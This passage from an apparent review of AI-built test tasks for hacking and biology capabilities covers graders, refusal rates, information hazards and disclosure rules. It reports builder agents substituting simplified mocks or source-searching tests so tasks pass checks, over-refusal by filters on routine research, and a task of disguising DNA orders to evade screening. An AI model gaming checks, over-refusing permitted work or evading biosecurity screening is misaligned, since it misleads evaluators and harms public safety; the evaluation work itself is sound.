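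The results were worse on flaws that nobody had prepared in advance. The agents attempted 554 and reported success on 499, but human reviewers rejected 187 of those, or 37%. In 94 cases the agents had replaced the vulnerable program with a mock, a simplified imitation. They had to in 42 of these, because the original was no longer available or was behind a paywall. In the rest, they had usually decided that the real software was too complicated. Another 51 tasks had tests that searched the source code for suspicious lines instead of running an attack.

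A mock task can pass every automatic check, because the same process produces the imitation flaw, the attack and the fix. But it lacks most of what makes the real task hard, such as finding the flaw in a large program. A model's success on a mock is therefore less alarming, and its failure is harder to interpret.

One of the agents was assigned to catch mocks, but it sometimes accepted the other agents' excuses for them. A separate model judge made the same mistake and wrongly approved 16 of 70 cases. After the researchers gave the judge a list of specific faults and told it to ignore the builders' explanations, it agreed with human reviewers on all 500 cases they tried. This could greatly reduce the experts' work, but the judge may be less accurate on new software, especially if the researchers used some of the 500 cases to write the list.

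### What should count as a successful attack

A working task still needs a fair grader. Many security tests accept an attack if it crashes the vulnerable version of a program but not the patched one. *SEC-bench Pro* shows that this rule can make strong models look much weaker than they are. GPT-5.5 solved 106 of the 137 Linux tasks according to the researchers' final verdicts, but only 52 by this rule. The rule rejects a valid attack if the patched program still crashes because of a neighbouring flaw or stops with a harmless error.

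Counting any crash of the vulnerable version as a success overcounts successes. On one browser engine, Claude Opus 4.6 caused a crash in 42 tasks but found the intended flaw in only 23. Lee and colleagues instead run each attack on the vulnerable version, the patched version and the latest one, and have a language model judge the evidence from all three. Across all the models tested, the judge found 451 of 464 genuine successes and wrongly accepted four other attempts, while the before-and-after rule missed 204 of the genuine successes.

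By contrast, Lee and Brumley (2026) argue in *ExploitBench* that a model judge is too inaccurate for this work. Their test covers 41 known flaws in V8, Chrome's JavaScript engine. For each flaw, a model can earn credit for up to 16 achievements, grouped into five levels. The lowest level only requires the model's input to reach the faulty code. Higher levels require the model to trigger the flaw, read or change protected memory, get past the engine's internal barrier, and finally run code of its choice.

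Ordinary programs verify every step. To test whether a model can read protected memory, for example, the grader puts a new random number there for each attempt and checks whether the model can report it. The model can't pass by claiming success or by repeating a number memorised from an earlier attempt.

The two approaches conflict less than they seem to. A random number is a good test of whether a model has gained control of memory, but it can't show which of several flaws caused a crash. One of *ExploitBench*'s lower levels requires the program to crash before the patch and exit cleanly after it, so *SEC-bench Pro*'s criticism applies there. The criticism matters less at the higher levels, which are the most relevant to danger.

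Fixed stages provide graded difficulty without anyone having to write harder tasks. They also separate the ability to cause a crash from the ability to exploit the flaw, which a single pass mark would have merged. The eight publicly available models nearly always reached the faulty code and often caused a crash, so a test that stopped at crashes would have been nearly saturated. Of these models, only GPT-5.5 got past the engine's barrier in the main experiment, and on just one flaw. Anthropic's unreleased Mythos Preview ran its own code on 18 of the 41 flaws.

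The results also depended on the software around the model. With OpenAI's own coding tool, GPT-5.5 went one step further on the same flaw and ran its own code, so a failure in the standard setup wouldn't have shown that the model lacked the ability. Partial credit also stops being enough once a model reaches the top stage on nearly every flaw, and evaluators then need harder targets.

### New arrangements of known flaws

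These projects mostly repackage problems that people devised or flaws that people found. Some later work changes the problems more, but not always to make them harder. *Capture the Flags* (2026) describes Evolve-CTF, a tool that rewrites 16 existing competition problems in many ways while keeping the flaw and the basic method of attack. The tool helps show whether a model has memorised a problem, and the paper says it isn't meant to test new skills.

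Models may have memorised publicly disclosed flaws. In Luo and colleagues' tests, nearly every model did worse on flaws disclosed after its release than on earlier ones. The researchers attribute this more to the models' familiarity with the older software than to memory of particular fixes. Familiarity makes a model look more capable, so it doesn't create false reassurance, but it makes scores on old and new tasks hard to compare.

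In *CyberFactory*, Yang, Li and colleagues (2026) convert recently disclosed flaws into training tasks, then make the set harder by dropping those for which existing models can already write a working attack. This filter keeps badly built tasks as well as hard ones, so an evaluator who borrowed the method would first need a known working attack for each task.

*RangeFactory* (Jiang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) comes closest to having models invent new tasks. It combines known flaws into attacks on fictional company networks, where a model must break into one computer, use it to reach a second, and continue to a third. This resembles a real intrusion more than exploiting a single flaw does.

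Joining flaws at random rarely works. If breaking into the first computer only lets an intruder read files, for instance, it won't help with a second attack that requires running commands. The builder agents therefore attack each flaw on its own first and record what the attack needs and what it makes possible. A program uses these records to propose chains in which every step allows the next. Of 200 chains proposed by each method, 60% of those built this way worked from start to finish, compared with 4% of the random ones.

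In the final check, agents tried to carry out the whole attack, with instructions for each separate flaw. All the agents used DeepSeek-V4-Pro. Of 1,840 candidate networks, 1,148 passed. These contain only 287 different chains, because each chain appears in four networks of different sizes.

In one experiment, 190 of 200 well-matched candidate networks started up correctly, but the agents completed the attack in only 120. A weaker check that tested only whether a network started would have accepted 70 more tasks, which nobody had shown to be solvable. CTF-Forge's automatic check is of this kind, although a competition problem has fewer parts that can go wrong.

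The full chains were harder than the single flaws they began with. The table shows how often each model completed each stage when it was told which flaws were present but not how to attack them.

| Model | First computer | All three computers |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Kimi-K3 | 73.8% | 55.7% |
| GLM-5.2 | 62.8% | 41.2% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 57.8% | 36.2% |
| GPT-5.6-Luna | 44.3% | 23.5% |

DeepSeek-V4-Pro built the tasks but came third at solving them, so it had no obvious advantage on its own test. The best model in the comparison still failed 44% of the time. A weaker solver could build tasks this hard because it had access to the separate attacks, which the solvers did not. DeepSeek-V4-Pro completed every accepted chain with that access and about a third of them without it.

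The extra difficulty seems to come more from the number of steps than from harder steps. Kimi-K3 broke into the first computer 74% of the time, and after each success it broke into the next one about 87% of the time. If its success rate had been 74% at every step, it would have completed only 40% of the chains. The later steps may look easier partly because only the attempts that were going well reached them. As with other long chains, difficulty that comes from the number of steps may not last.

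Adding ordinary computers to the network lowered the success rate by about 10 percentage points between the smallest and largest networks. A real intruder would face the same distraction but could take far longer than the hour each model had.

The check also rejects some sound tasks. Kimi-K3 retried 150 candidates that DeepSeek-V4-Pro had failed to complete and succeeded on 12. Those 12 were solvable but too difficult for the builder to confirm, even with instructions.

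The yields of the four building projects are easier to compare side by side.

| Project | Attempted | Passed automatic checks | Human review |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Zhuo and colleagues | 658 | 650 | Tested a tenth by hand |
| *SEC-bench* | 898 | 200 | Corrected 17 of 200 |
| Luo and colleagues | 554 | 499 | Rejected 187 of 499 |
| Jiang and colleagues | 1,840 | 1,148 | Found that 4 of 150 had altered the original flaw |

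A high yield mostly reflects a check that was easy to pass or agents that found a way around it. The projects also started with different material, so the table doesn't rank their methods. It is still a reason to consider what a task had to do to pass before judging a project by how many passed.

Models may eventually supply the flaws as well. While building and running *SEC-bench Pro*, the researchers' agents found two previously unknown flaws in V8, one of which earned a $20,000 reward from Google. After the software's maker fixes such a flaw, an evaluator could turn it into a task that nobody has seen before. Evaluators would then no longer depend on human discoveries, but a successor could probably find most of the flaws its predecessor found.

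### Why biology is harder to check

Suppose a model writes a question about why a culture of baker's yeast has stopped growing, and gives low oxygen as the answer. Running code can't confirm that answer. Somebody may have to grow the yeast again under different conditions, then repeat the experiment to rule out chance. An experienced technician might recognise the cause from the culture's smell or colour. This tacit knowledge seldom appears in the papers models learn from, so a model may fail to write questions that depend on it, or may answer them incorrectly.

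Some biological work happens entirely on a computer, so a program can check it. *ABC-Bench* (Liu, Nedungadi and colleagues, 2026) tests AI agents on three such jobs: writing instructions for a laboratory robot, designing short pieces of DNA that will join into a longer one, and disguising a DNA order so that it gets past the screening that suppliers use to catch dangerous requests. The researchers, most of them at the biosecurity organisation SecureBio, set rules for a correct answer, and a program applies them. For the robot task, the program checks that the script runs and that the volumes, ingredients and temperature steps are right.

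The researchers also tested one of the tasks in a real laboratory. OpenAI's o4-mini-high wrote scripts for a robot to join harmless DNA from a commercial kit, and a person loaded the scripts and passed any error messages back to the model. Sequencing confirmed that all three experiments produced the intended DNA. The model did better here than in the simulated test, probably because it corrected its scripts after seeing the errors, whereas in the simulation it didn't always check its own work. A low score on the simulated test would therefore have understated what the model could do with a person's help.

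For a human comparison, biologists with relevant experience spent 175 hours on the three jobs, averaging 33%, 22% and 20%. Low expert scores can be a sign of flawed tasks, but some models scored 100% on the robot and DNA-design jobs, so at least those two are solvable. Those two jobs can also no longer measure the upper limit of the best models' abilities.

The screening job was the hardest, and the researchers note that it has no published method. That is a reason to doubt that a model could have thought of it, or worked out how to grade it, from the literature alone. Several recent models refused the job every time, so their results show nothing about whether they could do it. (The researchers excluded refusals from the scores.)

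Models could still help with this computer-based part of biology. Each job in *ABC-Bench* has up to ten versions that differ in details such as the DNA sequence. Once people have written the rules for a correct answer, a model could produce many more versions and the program could grade them. The new versions would narrow the margin of error but would test the same three skills.

Tests of practical laboratory knowledge depend more heavily on people. Götting and colleagues' Virology Capabilities Test, published in 2025, has 322 questions about troubleshooting virology experiments, based on material from dozens of specialists. Expert virologists with internet access averaged about 22% on questions chosen to match their own fields, while OpenAI's o3 scored about 44%. If a typical specialist gets most of the questions wrong, a single reviewer can't reliably check a new question, whether a person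 or a model wrote it. An evaluator would need several people with directly relevant experience, or would have to run an experiment.

The Biothreat Benchmark Generation Framework, also from 2025, begins with a structured list of what a biological attack would involve and attaches questions to each part. Its pilot covers only bacteria. The developers gathered more than 7,000 candidate questions from a web-based exercise, from people deliberately probing for dangerous answers, and from existing tests. They then removed duplicates, questions whose answers wouldn't help an attacker much, and other poor items, which left 1,010. The list ties every question to a step in a real threat, which competitions between models don't do. A model could supply more candidates with little effort, but judging what would help an attacker takes expertise that no automatic test can replace.

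*BioSecBench-Refusal* (Wintermute, Bhasin and colleagues, 2026) also used human authors, with fourteen specialists writing all 107 tasks and reviewing one another's work. It measures whether models refuse dangerous requests, not what they can do, but it shows another skill that a task generator would need. In 46 tasks, the request sounds ordinary and the danger becomes clear only when the solver analyses an attached file. Whoever writes such a task has to know what the file contains and be sure that a competent solver could work it out. The researchers restrict access to the full set.

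### Use by AI developers

OpenAI has adopted *SEC-bench Pro*, a set of AI-built security tasks, to evaluate its newest models, including GPT-5.5-Cyber and GPT-5.6, according to Lee and colleagues. Agents rebuilt the software for those tasks, but people had reported the flaws, and the adoption doesn't show how much the results affect decisions about release. In biology, Anthropic and OpenAI report results on *ABC-Bench* tasks in the documents that accompany their models. People designed those tasks, so the results show developers relying on automatic grading, which is a much smaller step than letting a model decide what to test.

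Outside evaluators may have fewer models to choose from for writing tasks than developers do. Lee and colleagues couldn't test newer Claude models on *SEC-bench Pro* because safeguards blocked security work on the service they used, and the refusals in *ABC-Bench* show a similar obstacle in biology. A model that refuses to attempt a dangerous task may well refuse to write one. CTF-Forge and *RangeFactory* both used open DeepSeek models, though Zhuo and colleagues said they did so because other companies restrict the use of their models' output for training. Unless developers give trusted evaluators special access, evaluators may have to use weaker models to write tests for the strongest ones.

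## Risks from generating hazardous task content, and the rules for handling it

A model that doesn't refuse would let trusted evaluators write harder tests, but it would also leave them with a large stock of dangerous questions and worked answers. That stock is an information hazard, a risk that comes from creating or spreading true information. Tests written by experts carry the same risk, but a generator makes the stock much larger and leaves parts of it where people may not think to look.

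### What a generator leaves behind

An expert who needs one hard task usually writes one, perhaps after a few false starts, whereas a generator writes many drafts and the evaluator discards most of them. In the earlier example of 1,000 drafts, the filter kept 145 and rejected 855. All 855 rejects were sound, because the filter dropped a draft only when an existing model had solved it. The rejects therefore include 19 times as many working tasks as the finished test. A leaked file of their answers would be useful to people whose models refuse to provide them, although these tasks are easier and anyone with a capable and willing model could get the answers directly.

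Generating and running a test also leaves copies of its solutions outside the finished test. In *BenchEvolver*, each accepted task becomes the starting point for the next, so its reference solution goes into the instructions for every further attempt. The same solution may also appear in error logs, in requests to a model that reviews it, and on the servers of the company that runs the generator. When a target model passes a task, its transcript contains another worked solution. If ten models each attempt every task in a 50-task test six times and pass half the time, they leave 1,500 such transcripts, as they would with a test written by people.

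A generator may also connect facts that nobody has connected before. *DRYLAB-Bench* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) used AI to help write biosecurity scenarios, which experts then reviewed. The proteins, genetic sequences and measurements behind the scenarios were already public, but the team plans to withhold the prompts for the most severe scenarios and the list that links them to the measured answers. Withholding these makes sense if much of the danger comes from connecting the public facts. A generator might make a dangerous connection in a rejected draft that nobody reads, whereas an expert who made one would often recognise the danger.

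### Why the solution is usually worse than the question

Suppose a task is to open a certain model of safe without damaging it. A burglar could learn how from the reference solution, which the evaluator has confirmed works. The question alone wouldn't help him, since he already wanted to open the safe. Checking the solution makes the task fairer, but it also removes much of the uncertainty that would otherwise slow an attacker down.

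The difference is largest when the answer isn't published anywhere. Liu and colleagues justify publishing *ABC-Bench* partly by arguing that its tasks test capabilities the public literature already documents. But the hardest of the three jobs has no published method, so a good solution would be new information. They left that job's prompt out of the paper, and their rule-based grader doesn't need a worked answer.

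In cybersecurity, a solution loses much of its value once the software's maker fixes the flaw and users install the fix. A dangerous biological method has no equivalent fix, so it can stay dangerous for much longer.

A question can do harm by pointing to a weakness. Biosecurity researchers call this an attention hazard. For example, a study of refusals found one dangerous subject on which most of the models tested answered every question. The researchers published the finding but did not name the subject.

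### When the generator refuses

*BioTIER* (Marshall, Medeiros and colleagues, 2026) put 542 questions written by 15 specialists to 52 models. The researchers think models should refuse 398 of the questions, at least from ordinary users, and answer the other 144. Claude Sonnet 4.6 refused 96.4% of the dangerous questions, compared with 28.1% for the older Claude Sonnet 4 and 5.6% for DeepSeek-V3.1. Liu and colleagues saw a similar change between the two Claude models in *ABC-Bench*. Sonnet 4 attempted every task, while Sonnet 4.6 refused the hardest one every time, even though the researchers had worded the request to hide its purpose.

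An evaluator can usually find a model that will answer dangerous questions. In tests by Marshall and colleagues, DeepSeek-V3.1 answered 379 of 398 such questions in most of its attempts. But the tests recorded only whether a model answered, not whether its answer was correct, and a model that answers but is weaker in biology may write tasks with wrong solutions.

Many refusals come from a separate filter on the company's servers, not from the model. In *BioSecBench-Refusal*, Wintermute and colleagues tested 16 combinations of models and agent software. Refusal rates ranged from 7% to 74% on routine research tasks and from 1% to 62% on tasks with a concealed danger. Nearly every combination refused the routine tasks more often than the dangerous ones, apparently because the routine tasks contained more alarming words. With GPT-5.5, the filter blocked 40% of the routine tasks and the model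 refused only 4%. A request to write a test about pathogens would contain similar words, so a filter might well block it even if the evaluator had a good reason for it.

Filters can also interfere with checking. When Wintermute and colleagues asked models only to judge whether a request was acceptable, GPT-5.5 with one type of agent software turned down 60% of the routine tasks, and the filter accounted for two-thirds of those refusals. Even when a model could judge for itself, it often missed the concealed danger. An evaluator therefore shouldn't rely on a model to identify the most hazardous drafts in a batch.

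Refusal rates also change without warning. Marshall and colleagues retested four models on July 2, 2026, weeks after their first tests. The table shows the share of dangerous questions each model refused.

| Model | First test | July 2 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 94.9% | 95.0% |
| Grok 4.20 | 80.2% | 68.0% |
| GPT-5.5 | 67.2% | 52.3% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 45.5% | 73.5% |

The share of Gemini's refusals that came from a filter rose from none in the first test to nearly all in July. An evaluator who used the same generator and instructions on both dates could have ended up with quite different tests.

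Neither study asked a model to write a test task, so the rates can't be applied directly to task writing. A model might be more willing to help with a safety test than with an experiment, or it might be more reluctant to supply a full solution. The studies also provide little evidence about models that agree to help but withhold something. Marshall and colleagues count a partial answer as an answer, but a partial answer could ruin a test task. If the generator leaves out a difficult requirement, the task becomes too easy, and the evaluator will probably notice when every model passes. The evaluator may never notice that a task is impossible because the generator left out a file or fact the solver needs.

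Open refusals also distort a test. Suppose a generator refuses 10% of requests for tasks on ordinary laboratory skills and 90% of requests for tasks on the most dangerous step. From 100 requests of each kind, the evaluator gets 90 ordinary tasks but only 10 on the step that matters most. The evaluator can at least count these refusals and see which topics are short of tasks.

A developer can avoid the problem by using a version of its model that it hasn't trained to refuse and by turning off the filters. But anyone who gets access to that model can ask it for dangerous answers directly, without stealing a test, so access to it has to be more restricted than access to the tasks it writes. Marshall and colleagues recommend that verified scientists get answers on some sensitive subjects, while the most dangerous subjects stay closed to nearly everyone. They also warn that people share passwords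 and that checking someone's identity doesn't reveal what they intend to do.

### Tests that double as training material

A hard task with an automatic grader is also a good training exercise. In reinforcement learning, a model attempts the task many times, the grader marks each attempt, and training makes the successful approaches more likely. Common versions of the method learn from the differences between good and bad attempts at the same task. If a share *p* of the attempts succeed, the variance of the marks is

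p(1 − p)

The training signal from a test is zero when every attempt passes or every attempt fails, and highest when half of them pass. A model therefore learns almost nothing from a saturated test. Making the test harder, until the model passes about half the time, makes it useful again for both training and measurement.

*BenchEvolver* used its generated tasks for both testing and training. The small model gpt-oss-20b trained on the original programming problems and harder ones it had written. Its success rate rose by 8.7 and 8.3 percentage points on two held-out problem sets, compared with about 5 and 6 points from training on the original problems alone. The researchers present this as an advantage, and for ordinary programming it is. But training a model this way on tests of hacking or weapons knowledge would strengthen the ability the evaluator is trying to detect.

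CTF-Dojo comes closest to showing this for a dangerous capability. Zhuo and colleagues trained open models on 486 successful attempts at its AI-built hacking exercises. The largest model's average success rate on three other hacking tests rose from 22.0% to 31.9%, and more training examples generally brought larger gains. These were fairly weak models from 2025, so a leading model might gain much less from the same exercises. The researchers acknowledge that their method makes powerful hacking agents easier to train, but they decided to release the code, arguing that open research with safeguards will strengthen defences.

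Their results are also a reason to guard the solutions more closely than the tasks. When the researchers gave models players' published solutions as hints, the average number of exercises a model solved rose from 168 to 217 out of 658, although fewer than a quarter of the exercises had a matching solution. Each extra success can become a training example. A test's hardest tasks, which no current model passes, are nearly useless for reinforcement learning on their own, because every attempt gets the same score. If the solutions leak too, a developer can train a model on them directly.

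### Protections and what they cost

One way to avoid writing dangerous material is to ask about something close to it. For example, a test of whether people could open a certain safe could ask about earlier research on safe locks, an obsolete model of the safe, or how one part of the lock works. *The WMDP Benchmark* (Li, Pan and colleagues, 2024) used such proxy questions for biological, chemical and cyber weapons. Academics and consultants wrote 4,157 multiple-choice questions, and at least two experts from different organisations checked each one. The project cost more than $200,000, or about $50 a question. The final version has 3,668 questions. According to the Center for AI Safety's page on the benchmark, the team also left especially hazardous questions out of the public set and took legal advice on export controls.

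Li and colleagues reason that a model with a low score probably lacks the knowledge to help an attacker, while a model with a high score may still be unable to use that knowledge. This inability argument depends on how closely the proxy questions track dangerous capability. *Deep Ignorance* (2025) points out that the biology questions don't measure that capability directly, because it may also require using tools or interpreting images. It adds that models can pick the right option through shortcuts instead of knowledge. Shortcuts raise scores, so they don't make a model look safer than it is.

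WMDP is partly a test of unlearning, which removes hazardous knowledge from a model. A low score is weaker evidence that the model lacks this knowledge if the developer trained it specifically to lower the score. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026) warns that developers can optimise a model for a benchmark instead of the underlying ability. There is some evidence that this didn't happen with WMDP, since the Center for AI Safety reports that unlearning based on the public material also removed knowledge that the private, more hazardous questions tested.

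Proxies look well suited to AI generation, since a released model should be more willing to write them than hazardous tasks. But they are close to the limit of what models will discuss, where the most cautious models refuse too much. Claude Sonnet 4.6 answered only 76.3% of the harmless questions in *BioTIER*, and most of those it refused were about subjects closely related to dangerous ones. Proxies are also hard to devise for long practical tasks, where the danger may come from completing the whole sequence.

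Restricting access allows evaluators to use more realistic material. Wintermute and colleagues published two of their 107 tasks as examples and restrict access to the full set. Marshall and colleagues share theirs on request with organisations that have a record in AI safety research. They also withhold some questions so they can tell if a model has trained on the rest. Developers may keep tests entirely in-house. The *Code World Model Preparedness Report* (2026), for instance, separates public evaluations from private ones on dual-use abilities, which have both harmless and harmful uses.

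Evaluators can also keep the solutions apart from the tasks. Some exercises in CTF-Dojo come with only an irreversible hash of the flag. The grader hashes the player's answer and compares the two hashes, so it never contains the flag. This works only when there is one exact answer, so separation is harder for tasks with many valid answers. Hashing also hides mistakes, because nobody can see from a hash that the original flag was wrong. Zhuo and colleagues found four such errors in the collection they used. At least one reviewer still has to see a solution to confirm that the task is possible.

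That reviewer has to be both qualified and trustworthy, which further narrows an already small group of specialists. The work can also be unpleasant. Wang and colleagues briefed their experts on the sensitive material, obtained their consent, and let them decline to review any scenario. Eight reviewers could finish the 644 hours of checking in the earlier example in two weeks, instead of the sixteen weeks one reviewer would need, but eight people would then have seen dangerous solutions. Showing each reviewer only a share of the tasks would be safer, but someone would then have to make sure that the shares add up to a balanced test.

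### What the published guidance covers

The most detailed guidance on disclosing biological tests comes from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members include Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI. The Frontier Model Forum's *Preliminary Reporting Tiers for AI Bio Safety Evaluations* (2025) sorts information into three levels:

| Who should see it | Examples |
| --- | --- |
| The public | General methods, main findings, limitations and a harmless example question |
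| Trusted networks, such as government agencies and other developers | Full threat models and detailed methods |
| Only those responsible for managing the risk | Private test sets, training data and specific weaknesses of a model |

The levels are defaults. A finding that would normally be public moves to a stricter level if it reveals a new threat.

The brief doesn't mention tasks that models write. A finished AI-written test clearly belongs with the private test sets, but it's unclear where rejected drafts and generator logs belong. The generator's instructions are harder to classify. They look like a detailed method, which the brief would let trusted networks see, but anyone with a model that doesn't refuse could use them to recreate much of the test. Evaluators should probably treat them as strictly as the test itself.

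None of the titles in the Frontier Model Forum's *Publications*, a list that runs to the end of July 2026, refers to model-written tests. NIST's *Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models* (2025), a draft from the US standards agency, is one of a set of voluntary guidelines on the misuse of powerful models, a much broader subject than handling test material. Export-control law is binding, and presumably applies to a dangerous solution whether a person or a model wrote it. Beyond that, research teams seem to be setting their own rules. For AI-written tests, those rules should at least specify who may run the generator, where its logs are stored, and when the team deletes rejected drafts.

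### The case against secrecy

Secrecy makes a test harder to check. Li and colleagues released their questions partly because private tests had kept outside researchers from studying how to reduce the risks. Outsiders have also found many of the flaws in well-known tests. FutureHouse, for example, could question the chemistry and biology answers in Humanity's Last Exam only because it could read them. AI-written tests need this scrutiny at least as much. Human reviewers rejected 37% of the new security tasks that Luo and colleagues' agents had reported as successes. If a company keeps its test private, the public has to trust that its own reviewers were equally strict.

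According to the Frontier Model Forum, some experts argue that a developer should disclose more when it claims that a model lacks a dangerous ability, because outsiders need to assess the claim and a model without the ability poses less danger. This is a good reason to publish the results and methods, but not the solutions to the tasks. A solution is more useful to an attacker when no model can solve the task, because the attacker can't get it by asking a model.

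Outsiders can check a test even if it isn't fully published. An evaluator could let a few independent specialists inspect the tasks and solutions on its own computers and publish their verdict. It could also report how many drafts it rejected and why, how many tasks no model has ever passed, and how many reference solutions someone has actually run. Those figures would help readers tell a hard test from a broken one without giving away any answers. The evaluator would need to record these figures before deleting the rejected drafts, since nobody could reconstruct them afterwards.
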